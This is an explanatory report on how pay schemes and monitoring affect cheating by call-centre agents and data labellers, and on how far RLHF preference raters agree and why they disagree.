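The company in this experiment changed its checks but not its pay scheme. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) varied the pay scheme instead. They hired 81 people through an online job board in Chicago to phone possible donors for a single shift of two and a half hours.

Each agent received a list of 198 names in a repeating pattern of two "cold" contacts followed by a "warm" one who had given in the past three years. Agents reported pledges from 7.1% of warm contacts but only 0.6% of cold ones. The charity also wanted new donors, so agents had instructions to call everyone in order and tick a box for each result. An agent in a hurry could skip the cold numbers and tick false results for them.

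If an agent skipped a contact and ticked "wrong number" or "no pledge", the contact would drop off the list, which hurt the charity. If the agent ticked "no answer", somebody on the next shift would have to call that unpromising number. For agents in a tournament, that person was their rival, so Flory and colleagues count a false "no answer" as sabotage. After each shift, the researchers compared the ticks with the telephone's record of the numbers dialled, which agents had no particular reason to expect.

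One group received flat pay. In the tournament group, base pay was lower, but whichever of two agents raised more in pledges got a $20 bonus. A third group had the same tournament but learned on arrival that their base pay would be higher than expected. The remaining 17 agents could choose between flat pay and the tournament, and 16 chose flat pay.

| | Flat pay | Tournament | Tournament with a raise |
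|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the shift | $30 | $20 or $40 | $40 or $60 |
| Agents | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Skipped a cold number and gave a false result | 50% | 94% | 69% |
| Left a skipped number for the next agent | 31% | 63% | 47% |
| Took a skipped number off the list | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| Average donations received per agent | $22 | $75 | $413 |

The tournament nearly doubled the share of agents who cheated, from 8 of 16 to 15 of 16. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, even in such small groups. The increase in sabotage alone is less certain.

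Half the agents on flat pay also gave at least one false result, although they had no bonus to win. Flory and colleagues acknowledge that some of these could be honest mistakes. Agents marked about 53 cold contacts each on average, so if they accidentally ticked the wrong box 1.3% of the time, half would have made at least one error. Without the flat-pay group, the researchers would have attributed all the false results to the tournament.

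The raise probably reduced cheating, but the evidence is weaker. The share of agents who cheated fell from 94% to 69% (22 of 32), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the separate falls in sabotage and other cheating were well short of it. Flory and colleagues conclude that the raise brought misbehaviour down to levels similar to those under flat pay. But only 16 agents were on flat pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between their 50% rate of cheating and the 69% rate with the raise.

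They attribute the fall to gratitude, and the larger donations are consistent with that. But these agents also had more money regardless of what they did, which may have made the same $20 bonus less tempting. Flat pay and the plain tournament both cost about $30 per agent, and the raise added $20. The extra donations would easily have covered the raise here, though single gifts of up to $1,000 make the averages unstable.

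Agents could have crossed untried warm contacts off the list to stop rivals from calling them, but they did this with only 0.6% of the warm numbers they had not dialled. They could also have invented pledges, as agents did in the earlier experiment. Flory and colleagues found no sign that the tournament encouraged this, but invented pledges would have been hard to distinguish from real pledges that went unpaid. About two-thirds of pledges never became donations, and nobody phoned the donors to ask whether they had pledged.

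The job lasted one evening, so agents had no future wages to lose, and in terms of the earlier model only conscience kept them from cheating. Permanent staff might cheat less for fear of dismissal, or more once they had learned what the employer checks. Everyone on a shift also had the same pay scheme, and something about one evening, such as a talkative group, could affect several agents at once, but the statistical tests treat agents as independent.

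Men and women seemed to react differently to competition. With it, the average number of false results rose from 0.8 to 6 among men and fell from 4 to 3.3 among women. Each of these groups had only 16 agents, so Flory and colleagues rightly treat the difference as only a hint.

Both experiments needed independent evidence to detect cheating, either from donors who could deny having made a pledge or from a log of the numbers dialled. Most preference labels can't be checked this way because there is no independent record of which answer was better. Only golden questions allow a comparable check, because their correct answers are known in advance.

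### Later experiments on monitoring

Pay and monitoring may also change each other's effects. In *Performance-based Pay, Performance Monitoring, and Dishonest Behavior*, researchers varied both and inferred dishonesty from the size of the prizes people claimed. Without monitoring, people on performance pay were more dishonest than those on fixed pay, but with monitoring they were less dishonest. The researchers had not predicted this, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result suggests that a call centre can't judge a bonus scheme without considering how it checks the work.

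Monitoring one part of a job can worsen performance on another part. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which students identified euro coins. Monitoring improved their accuracy only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made them less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring had no effect on theft.

Evidence from ordinary monitoring is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* describes a study by the psychologist Devasheesh Bhave, who analysed three months of call scores from a call centre and found that agents whom the employer monitored more often performed better. This was not an experiment, so the agents may also have differed in other ways. The psychologist Cornelius König reviewed research on employee monitoring in 2025 and found little evidence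 that electronic surveillance improved performance, according to Scientific American.

A later call-centre experiment was about feedback rather than cheating, but it also separated what the company did from what agents believed. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 new agents who collected overdue loans for a financial company in Asia. Each made 100 calls a day, and either a manager or an AI system reviewed five of them and emailed corrections. Regardless of who had reviewed the calls, the company told half the agents that the feedback came from a manager and the other half that it came from the AI system.

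| Average daily collections, local currency | Agents thought it was a manager | Agents thought it was the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A manager reviewed the calls | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| The AI system reviewed the calls | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Reviews by the AI system raised collections by 12.9% on average, but believing that a review came from the system lowered collections by 5.4%. Agents who believed this trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to the system. The reviewers had no say in dismissals, so a reduced fear of punishment is unlikely to explain the lower collections. The company randomly assigned individual agents, which avoids the main weakness of the 1994 fundraising experiment. But the experiment lasted only a month, and nobody measured whether agents misbehaved.

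The experiment most like data labelling took place outside call centres. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) studied 113 herders in northern Kenya who photographed grazing land and labelled what was there, including whether it had any grass. The project paid them per submission, up to ten a day. The herders knew they could lose the job for poor-quality work, but managers could not easily check quality.

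The researchers randomly assigned 34 workers to get a call from their supervisor every five days. The supervisor told them which grass labels from the day before looked wrong and how many photos were poor. Another 34 got a call only about how many photos they had sent and how many they had labelled as showing grass, and 45 got no calls. Pay stayed the same for everyone.

Among workers who received the critical calls, the chance of a blurry or badly angled photo fell by more than 70% of its average level. Photo faults that the supervisor had not mentioned fell by about four percentage points, and fewer workers left early. The calls without criticism did not have these effects. Workers apparently took more care once they knew somebody was looking at the quality of their work, although advice on how to take a photo may have helped too.

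The grass labels did not become more accurate. Across the study, only about 61% of them matched the majority view of online reviewers, who often disagreed among themselves. Brown grass can look like dirt in a photo, and the herders had seen the land itself, so some of the supervisor's corrections were probably wrong. Accuracy did rise among workers who later said the calls had helped them do the job, but not among those who had found the calls confusing.

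## Workplace studies of gaming by call agents and data workers

The fundraising experiments could measure cheating because the researchers had defined it beforehand. The researchers would have missed any shortcut they hadn't thought of. People who have done the work can describe such shortcuts and explain what a worker gains from each, though they seldom know how many of their colleagues use them.

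### Short calls and low transfer rates

Elliott's *Breaking the Cycle* (2019) describes eight months at a call centre in Newcastle where the outsourcing company Convergys answered calls for PayPal. Agents could earn bonuses for short calls, short holds, few transfers to other departments, little paperwork between calls and good customer surveys.

Agents lowered their transfer rate by giving callers another department's number to ring instead of transferring them, so callers spent longer on the phone. Agents also shortened calls by hurrying vulnerable customers off the line, either by faking empathy or by convincing them that they had caused the problem themselves. These customers kept ringing back because they still didn't understand what had gone wrong.

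Repeat calls can improve average handling time. If a caller needs three five-minute calls to solve a problem that an agent could have solved in one 12-minute call, the average falls from 12 minutes to five, although agents spend 15 minutes on the problem. A scorecard might not reveal this either, because an evaluator who heard only one of the three calls could credit the agent with "demonstrating empathy" for reciting a sympathetic phrase, without knowing that the customer had to ring again.

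These agents were not really deceiving their employer, Convergys, which taught them that their job was to get customers off the phone quickly. PayPal paid Convergys bonuses for meeting its targets, and the agents' tactics hurt PayPal's customers rather than Convergys, so Convergys had little reason to look for such tactics in its own quality checks. A company that outsources its calls may therefore need to score some of them itself, much as the IRS took national scoring away from its call-site managers.

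Managers at Convergys also played calls aloud in team meetings and had agents evaluate their own calls and those of colleagues. According to Elliott, the agents stretched out the meetings and evaluations to get more time away from the phones. This is one more reason not to judge calibration meetings by how much the participants like them.

### The "electronic panopticon"

Researchers have argued since the late 1990s about whether constant monitoring leaves agents any room to avoid work. Sue Fernie and David Metcalf called the call centre an "electronic panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell but no prisoner could tell when he was being watched. Call-centre software records conversations and times breaks to the second. Agents don't know which recordings a manager will play, so they have to behave well on every call.

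Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, reject the idea that monitoring makes supervisors' power perfect, and point to ways employees resisted it at a telecommunications call centre. Woodcock (2017), in *Working the Phones*, cites their view that call centres nonetheless attempt more control over office work than any employer had before.

The AI system in the experiment by Tong and colleagues reviewed calls and emailed corrections. This weakens an earlier argument against the claim that call centres are panopticons, which was that no electronic system could call an agent in for coaching or explain what was wrong with a conversation.

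Woodcock spent six months selling insurance in a British call centre. Kate Mulholland had earlier studied an Irish call centre where agents faked sales to meet their targets. Woodcock's colleagues could not do this, because financial rules applied to the product and a quality team checked the recording of every sale. They did talk about getting friends to buy a policy and cancel it before the first payment, and Woodcock is sure that any reliable method of faking sales would have become popular. Agents were also more careful about how they behaved on calls because they feared a bad recording, which could lose them their monthly bonus.

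Breaks were much easier to stretch, although the computer timed them. The setting for breaks also covered meetings and training, so an agent's total did not show how long the breaks had been. Supervisors had to walk along the rows and read each screen to check. Agents coming in from a smoke would restart the timer by quickly logging in and out, then go on to the break room.

Some supervisors had their own reasons to tolerate gaming. Agents could prolong the motivational briefing at the start of each shift by up to 45 minutes if several of them asked questions, which also let supervisors escape the call floor for longer. Supervisors let agents who had met their sales targets go home early because nothing else motivated people so well. Eventually agents were logged in for only 79% of their paid time, and the manager banned anyone from leaving before the last half hour. Supervisors got round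 the ban by taking successful agents into another room for "training" that consisted of games.

The company did catch one agent, who hung up whenever a customer answered and pretended to take notes between calls. His records showed almost no time in conversation. Supervisors dismissed him mid-shift, then spent at least half an hour warning the others. He stood out because his colleagues were taking calls. Comparing agents would be much less likely to reveal the longer breaks, since so many people took them.

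The monitoring therefore worked best where someone checked every case against a recording, and worst where it relied on a supervisor who gained from not enforcing the rule. But Woodcock was looking for resistance, took part in it, and had more to write about when workers broke the rules. Woodcock also accepts in the 2014 thesis, *A Workers' Inquiry in a UK Call Centre*, that one workplace can't support direct generalisations. The 79% figure includes people who left with permission, so it does not measure gaming.

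How managers use the monitoring may also affect how agents respond. According to Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, workers who received automated feedback as coaching could put it in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. When managers used such feedback in performance evaluations, that context often disappeared and the results became more arbitrary. Agents can ignore bad coaching, but they have to contest a bad score or learn to meet the software's criteria.

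### Time limits in data work

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the fullest recent account of American data workers, based on a survey of 160 people and 15 interviews. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organises Google's contractors, produced it with the advocacy group TechEquity. Both unions want better conditions for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer the survey. The respondents also include search raters, content moderators and others who may never have compared two model answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* likewise finds that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and related work, and little from preference ranking.

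About 69% of respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, said that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for only five. A rater on $14 an hour who took twice as long would therefore earn $7 an hour.

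Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, had harsher rules on some projects. A former worker said that if a rater went over the maximum time, the task expired and the rater earned nothing. One project allowed five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A rater who is nearly out of time has a strong reason to submit any answer at all.

The incentive is much the same as at Convergys, where agents also gained by finishing quickly and someone else suffered if the result was poor. Outsourcing adds to the pressure in both cases. A contractor on Google projects recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the contract.

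Raters who are paid only for tasks have good reason to rush them but, unlike call agents who are paid while idle, no reason to stall. When the computer in Woodcock's call centre ran out of numbers to dial, agents signalled to one another to keep quiet and enjoyed a paid rest. Among the data workers, 85% had to be on call when there were no tasks, but only 30% were paid for that time.

Raters who hurry are also sometimes following the rules. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that raters for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes and did not need to do a rigorous fact check under their guidelines. If they approved a false answer after a quick search, the guidelines were at fault because they allowed it.

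### Changing guidelines and unexplained penalties

Raters may also have trouble finding out what the standard is. Only 14% of respondents to the Communications Workers of America survey thought their employer had made the measures for staying in good standing completely clear. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The fact checker had an interest in blaming the instructions, but frequent revisions would make labels from different weeks hard to compare.

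Google's change to the rules for rating Gemini is another case of scorecard drift. Android Authority reports that raters had been told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In late 2024, according to the Communications Workers of America, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. After that, a high rating for a mathematical answer could mean that an unqualified person had found it clear and polite, whereas before it might have meant that a qualified person had checked the argument.

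*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, expected content moderators to reach 97% accuracy but forbade them to ask each other too many questions. The company had restricted workers' online conversations two weeks after union members used them to share a pay survey. Without the discussion that calibration relies on, workers have to infer the standard from the answers a checker marks wrong.

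Data workers may not learn much from reviews of their work. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without it had marked down their work. Managers often discouraged appeals and advised workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks instead. The IRS had the opposite problem with appeals. Its call sites could press them until too few errors remained in the score.

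Penalties can be severe. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of these received no pay while suspended. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker who compared answers from two models. The company suspended the worker's account for an unspecified breach of policy, and the worker never received the roughly $20 to $30 already earned.

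*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that insecure workers often give the answer they think the requester wants, to avoid losing money. It also found that requesters commonly select workers partly for how rarely they disagree with others. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a brief answer and 30% prefer a detailed one. A rater in the minority who answers honestly will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time, but can raise this to 70% by pretending to prefer the brief answer. If everyone in the minority does this, the labels will show complete agreement and the developer will never learn that 30% of raters wanted more detail.

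It is unclear how often developers punish preference raters for disagreeing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists whether to remove people who give too many unexpected responses among the choices a developer has to make, and finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none. Raters who don't know the policy may still choose the answers they think are expected.

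### Chatbots, extra accounts and random answers

Some raters use AI to make their judgements for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that companies have dismissed multiple contractors for using AI in their work on OpenAI's models. One contractor said companies had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI because they needed "a little boost" and took no joy in the work. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox it removes anyone it confirms has used AI this way.

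These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is, because the number of dismissals depends on how hard reviewers look and how well raters hide it. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern of a person's work, looking for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in written feedback. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it leaves little trace except the time taken, and strict time limits push honest raters to work fast too.

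The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because explanations would make AI use easier to hide. This is a sensible precaution against cheats, but it leaves an innocent rater with nothing specific to dispute. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's labelling platform MTurk, made the same complaint about unexplained suspensions to the Communications Workers of America. She argued that platforms should not punish good workers to stop scammers.

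A rater who copies a chatbot has much the same incentive as a fundraiser who invents a pledge, because both can earn money for output that the employer cannot easily verify. Invented pledges eventually fail to produce donations, but copied labels may look unusually good because raters who consult the same chatbot tend to agree. Their agreement raises kappa even though none of them has made an independent judgement.

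Developers can create a similar problem by asking people to verify a machine's labels. Munir and colleagues found that these workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible label than to do the extra work of disagreeing. Confirming it breaks no rule, but the final label still reflects the machine's output.

Multiple accounts can also make judgements look more independent than they are. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a newsletter's summary of press reports, describes private WhatsApp groups where labellers learned to use AI models for their tasks, hide their location, and keep several accounts in case a company suspended one. If one person controls two of the three accounts that label a pair and gives the same answer from both, that person decides the majority.

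A contractor who had worked on models for various companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Picking the worst answer takes at least as much effort as clicking at random and earns no more, so pay can't explain it. The contractor wanted to sabotage the training, but doubted that one rater among hundreds made much difference.

In a large pool, that doubt is reasonable. If nine raters in ten pick the better answer 80% of the time and the tenth clicks at random, the better answer still gets 77% of the votes. If the tenth is a saboteur who judges equally well but submits the opposite choice, it gets 74%. The effect is much larger when only three people label each pair. One random rater reduces the majority's accuracy from about 90% to 80%, and one saboteur reduces it to about 70%. The saboteur would be easier to catch, because a careful colleague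 would agree with them only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for the random rater.

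## How far preference raters disagree, and why

A rater who clicks at random lowers agreement, but so does a careful rater who likes shorter answers than the other raters do. A developer who sees only one pair of conflicting labels can't tell which kind of rater caused the conflict. It helps to know how much careful raters disagree, and how much of that clearer instructions or calibration could remove.

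### Agreement between raters

Even the researchers who design a labelling task often disagree about the labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with hired raters on 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summary choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers compared two summaries at a time and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Agreement among researchers was about the same in both studies after correcting for chance, since random picking would produce 25% agreement with four texts and 50% with two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, it was about 0.47 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020.

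*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The raters who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group 77.3%. If chance agreement was 50%, these raw figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Only the training group had passed a screening test, so the test evidently didn't select people who agreed unusually well.

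Recent agreement figures are no higher, although some look worse than they are because they count only unanimous answers. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people judge each answer, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the data points. But five people who each independently give the most common answer 76% of the time will all give it only 25% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four options and all agreed on 39% of samples, compared with 6% for random picking. Pairs of raters agreed 57% of the time on average, or about 0.42 after correcting for chance.

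Other recent work already allows for chance. Five people compared answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and raters for *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) picked the better of two research proposals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated agreement in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with every rater's label included. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report by far the highest figure:

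| Source | What raters judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Two research proposals | 0.24 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Two answers, five-point scale | 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of each answer, 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| *SocialArena* | Two answers, four options | about 0.42 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Two answers, ties allowed | 0.47 |
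| Wang and colleagues | Two answers, six-point scale, filtered labels | 0.89 |

Small differences between the rows mean little because the rows use different statistics. Zhang, Wang and their colleagues use a weighted kappa, which counts two opposite strong preferences as a much larger disagreement than a slight preference against a tie. The figures for research proposals and for the five people comparing answers are Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that works for any number of raters.

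The kappa of 0.89 is high partly because the developers filtered the labels before measuring agreement. They collected three to five labels for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those three were far apart. This kind of filtering can produce agreement even when the labels are random. Suppose five people toss coins to choose between two answers. At least three of the tosses must match, so a developer who keeps the three that agree most will always report perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but the kappa still depends on the filter as well as the raters. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

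The form of the question also affects agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 art experts score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The experts' agreement was 0.70 with scores and 0.80 with comparisons, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. One likely reason is that comparisons cancel out differences in how harshly the experts judge.

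*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined how experts and crowd workers differ, using MultiPref, which has labels from two of each for every comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time and gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict.

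Jha concludes that the labels depend on whom the developer hires, but the 9.2% reversal rate could arise even if experts and crowd workers had the same standards. If four raters each pick the better answer 82% of the time and are split into two pairs, the pairs will reach opposite verdicts in about 9% of the cases where the raters within each pair agree. Splitting a single group of raters at random would show how many reversals to expect without any difference between groups.

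The reversals largely cancelled out when Jha ranked the six models in the dataset, and the order was the same whichever raters judged them. But with ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that changing the raters would change the order. Jha suspects that reversals also matter more when training a reward model than in a short ranking, because training uses the individual labels, but did not test this.

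### Causes of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. A developer would like to know how much there is of each. Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed answer for preference data. They looked for "diverging preferences", where raters chose different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of them and noted the likely causes, of which one comparison could have several:

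| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. In another example, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes such a server, while the other plays the part and shows a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and more careful raters would not necessarily agree on which is better.

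Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. Their evidence is weakened by the fact that nobody asked the raters for their reasons. The researchers inferred them from the answers the raters compared, and a large difference in length is easy to notice whether or not it affected anyone's choice. When three of the researchers classified the same examples separately, their agreement was just under 0.6 (kappa).

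The guidelines also determine whether a disagreement is a matter of taste or error. If they don't mention length, a rater who prefers the long answer about necklaces differs in taste from one who prefers the short answer. If they tell raters to choose the shorter of two adequate answers, the first rater has made a mistake. A developer can therefore turn much of the disagreement about taste into error by writing a rule, and then reduce that error by training raters.

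The wording of a rule also affects how much raters agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that agreement (kappa) fell by about 0.07 when people labelled the same examples under reworded instructions. It cites an earlier study in which rewording lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Labelling companies may also add unwritten rules. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters managed by Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while those managed by another company, Translated, gave more hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, but the two companies also labelled different prompts.

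Some disagreements matter less because the answers are nearly equal. In the comparison of diffusion models, 63% of disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who chose a side. When both raters chose a side, their average kappa was 0.68. The summarisation researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. But Jha found that experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often when one model was much better overall as when the two were closely matched. This is only weak evidence that close calls don't cause disagreement, because a model that is much better overall may still give a similar answer to a particular prompt.

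A reward model trained on majority labels largely fails to distinguish a clear winner from a split among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref. On comparisons where raters agreed, it gave the favoured answer an average 79% chance of being preferred. Where most raters had called a tie, it still gave one answer a 66% chance. Its predictions were similar whether raters agreed or had diverging preferences, so it would push a language model towards one side of a question on which people were divided.

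### Asking the same rater twice

Two people can also disagree because neither has a settled view. The simplest way to check is to ask each person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their first choices and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be chance.

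Two raters with identical tastes would agree on only 68% of comparisons if each independently picked their usual side 80% of the time. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters therefore does not prove that their tastes differed, since inconsistency alone could produce it.

InstructGPT's developers also tested whether reward models trained on some raters could predict the choices of others. They divided the raters into five groups and trained each model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the groups shared most of their preferences. But the same researchers had selected and instructed all the raters, so a wider population could differ more.

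This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on individual taste, but both may be partly right. Some people always prefer short answers, while others have no firm view on length and choose differently from day to day. Either would look like a disagreement about length to someone reading the answers afterwards. Only repeated labels from the same raters can distinguish the two, and few preference datasets include any.

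People can judge some things consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same answers again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. But similarity is visible in the text, and judging it did not require the annotators to decide which answer they preferred.

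Ghafouri and colleagues examined inconsistency in two datasets. In one, PRISM, people score model answers out of 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by an average of 35 points.

They sorted the 44 cases by cause:

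| Judgement on the cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about Kanye West as a role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

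The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the table doesn't mean that raters have no real opinion in 57% of all labels. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting and so counted any inconsistency about one as having no opinion. A person might reasonably find a greeting adequate on one occasion and unremarkable on another, especially on a scale that doesn't define 100. Such scores would still be a poor guide for training, but the same person might answer consistently if asked to compare the greeting directly with a worse one.

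In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts, judged three to be equivalent in meaning, and decided which prompt should score higher in each of the other four. On the equivalent pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. On the other pairs, 8% of people scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

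The most extreme rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by adjusting boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to wording rather than meaning. But the rater may not have understood the second prompt, which sounds like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what the shutdown system prevents. If so, explaining the danger would help more than a rule about consistency.

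The paper's overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, is less useful than the results for the equivalent pairs because it counts any difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent, even when the rater correctly scored a worse prompt higher.

Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores. Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm because the remaining raters were stricter.

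Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ordinary random error would not lean in one direction like this. But the scale could produce much of the pattern. Someone who scores almost every prompt between 90 and 100 can't give two of those prompts scores 15 points apart, whereas someone who scores around 50 easily can. Dropping inconsistent raters may therefore select people who use the top of the scale, whether or not they judge more carefully.

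The researchers found inconsistencies even among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. Demographic, political and psychological differences explained almost none of the variation, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. The paper doesn't show whether filtering them out would produce a better reward model.

### A rater's own view or the developer's standard

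A developer has to decide what they want from raters before calling disagreement a fault. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Raters doing descriptive labelling report their own views, as in a survey, while those doing prescriptive labelling judge each case by a standard someone else has written.

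To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and asked them to label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but a short definition did not. People given the definition disagreed about much the same posts as people asked for their own opinions, apparently because they filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show that the guidelines were right about hate speech, but in prescriptive labelling a label counts as right if it follows the guidelines.

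The raw agreement of 72.5% is almost the same as that of InstructGPT's raters, but the kappa is much lower because most of these posts fell into one category.

Call scoring is prescriptive, meaning that evaluators apply the employer's standard rather than their own preferences. If a scorecard defines empathy poorly, evaluators fall back on their own ideas of it, but the employer regards that as a defect in the scorecard or the training. When two evaluators disagree, either at least one of them has misapplied the standard or the standard is unclear, and calibration is suited to both problems.

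Preference labelling often mixes the two kinds. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes InstructGPT's developers as saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which they passed on to raters through written instructions and answers in a chat room. The developers also marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is prescriptive labelling, but they also told raters to infer what the user wanted, looked for people sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and instructed them to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could read that as a request for company policy, public opinion or their own judgement.

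The standard also changed between stages. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rater comparing the same two answers could correctly choose a different one at each stage.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, researchers in Anthropic's early work mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement. But the researchers also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which made the judgements less independent.

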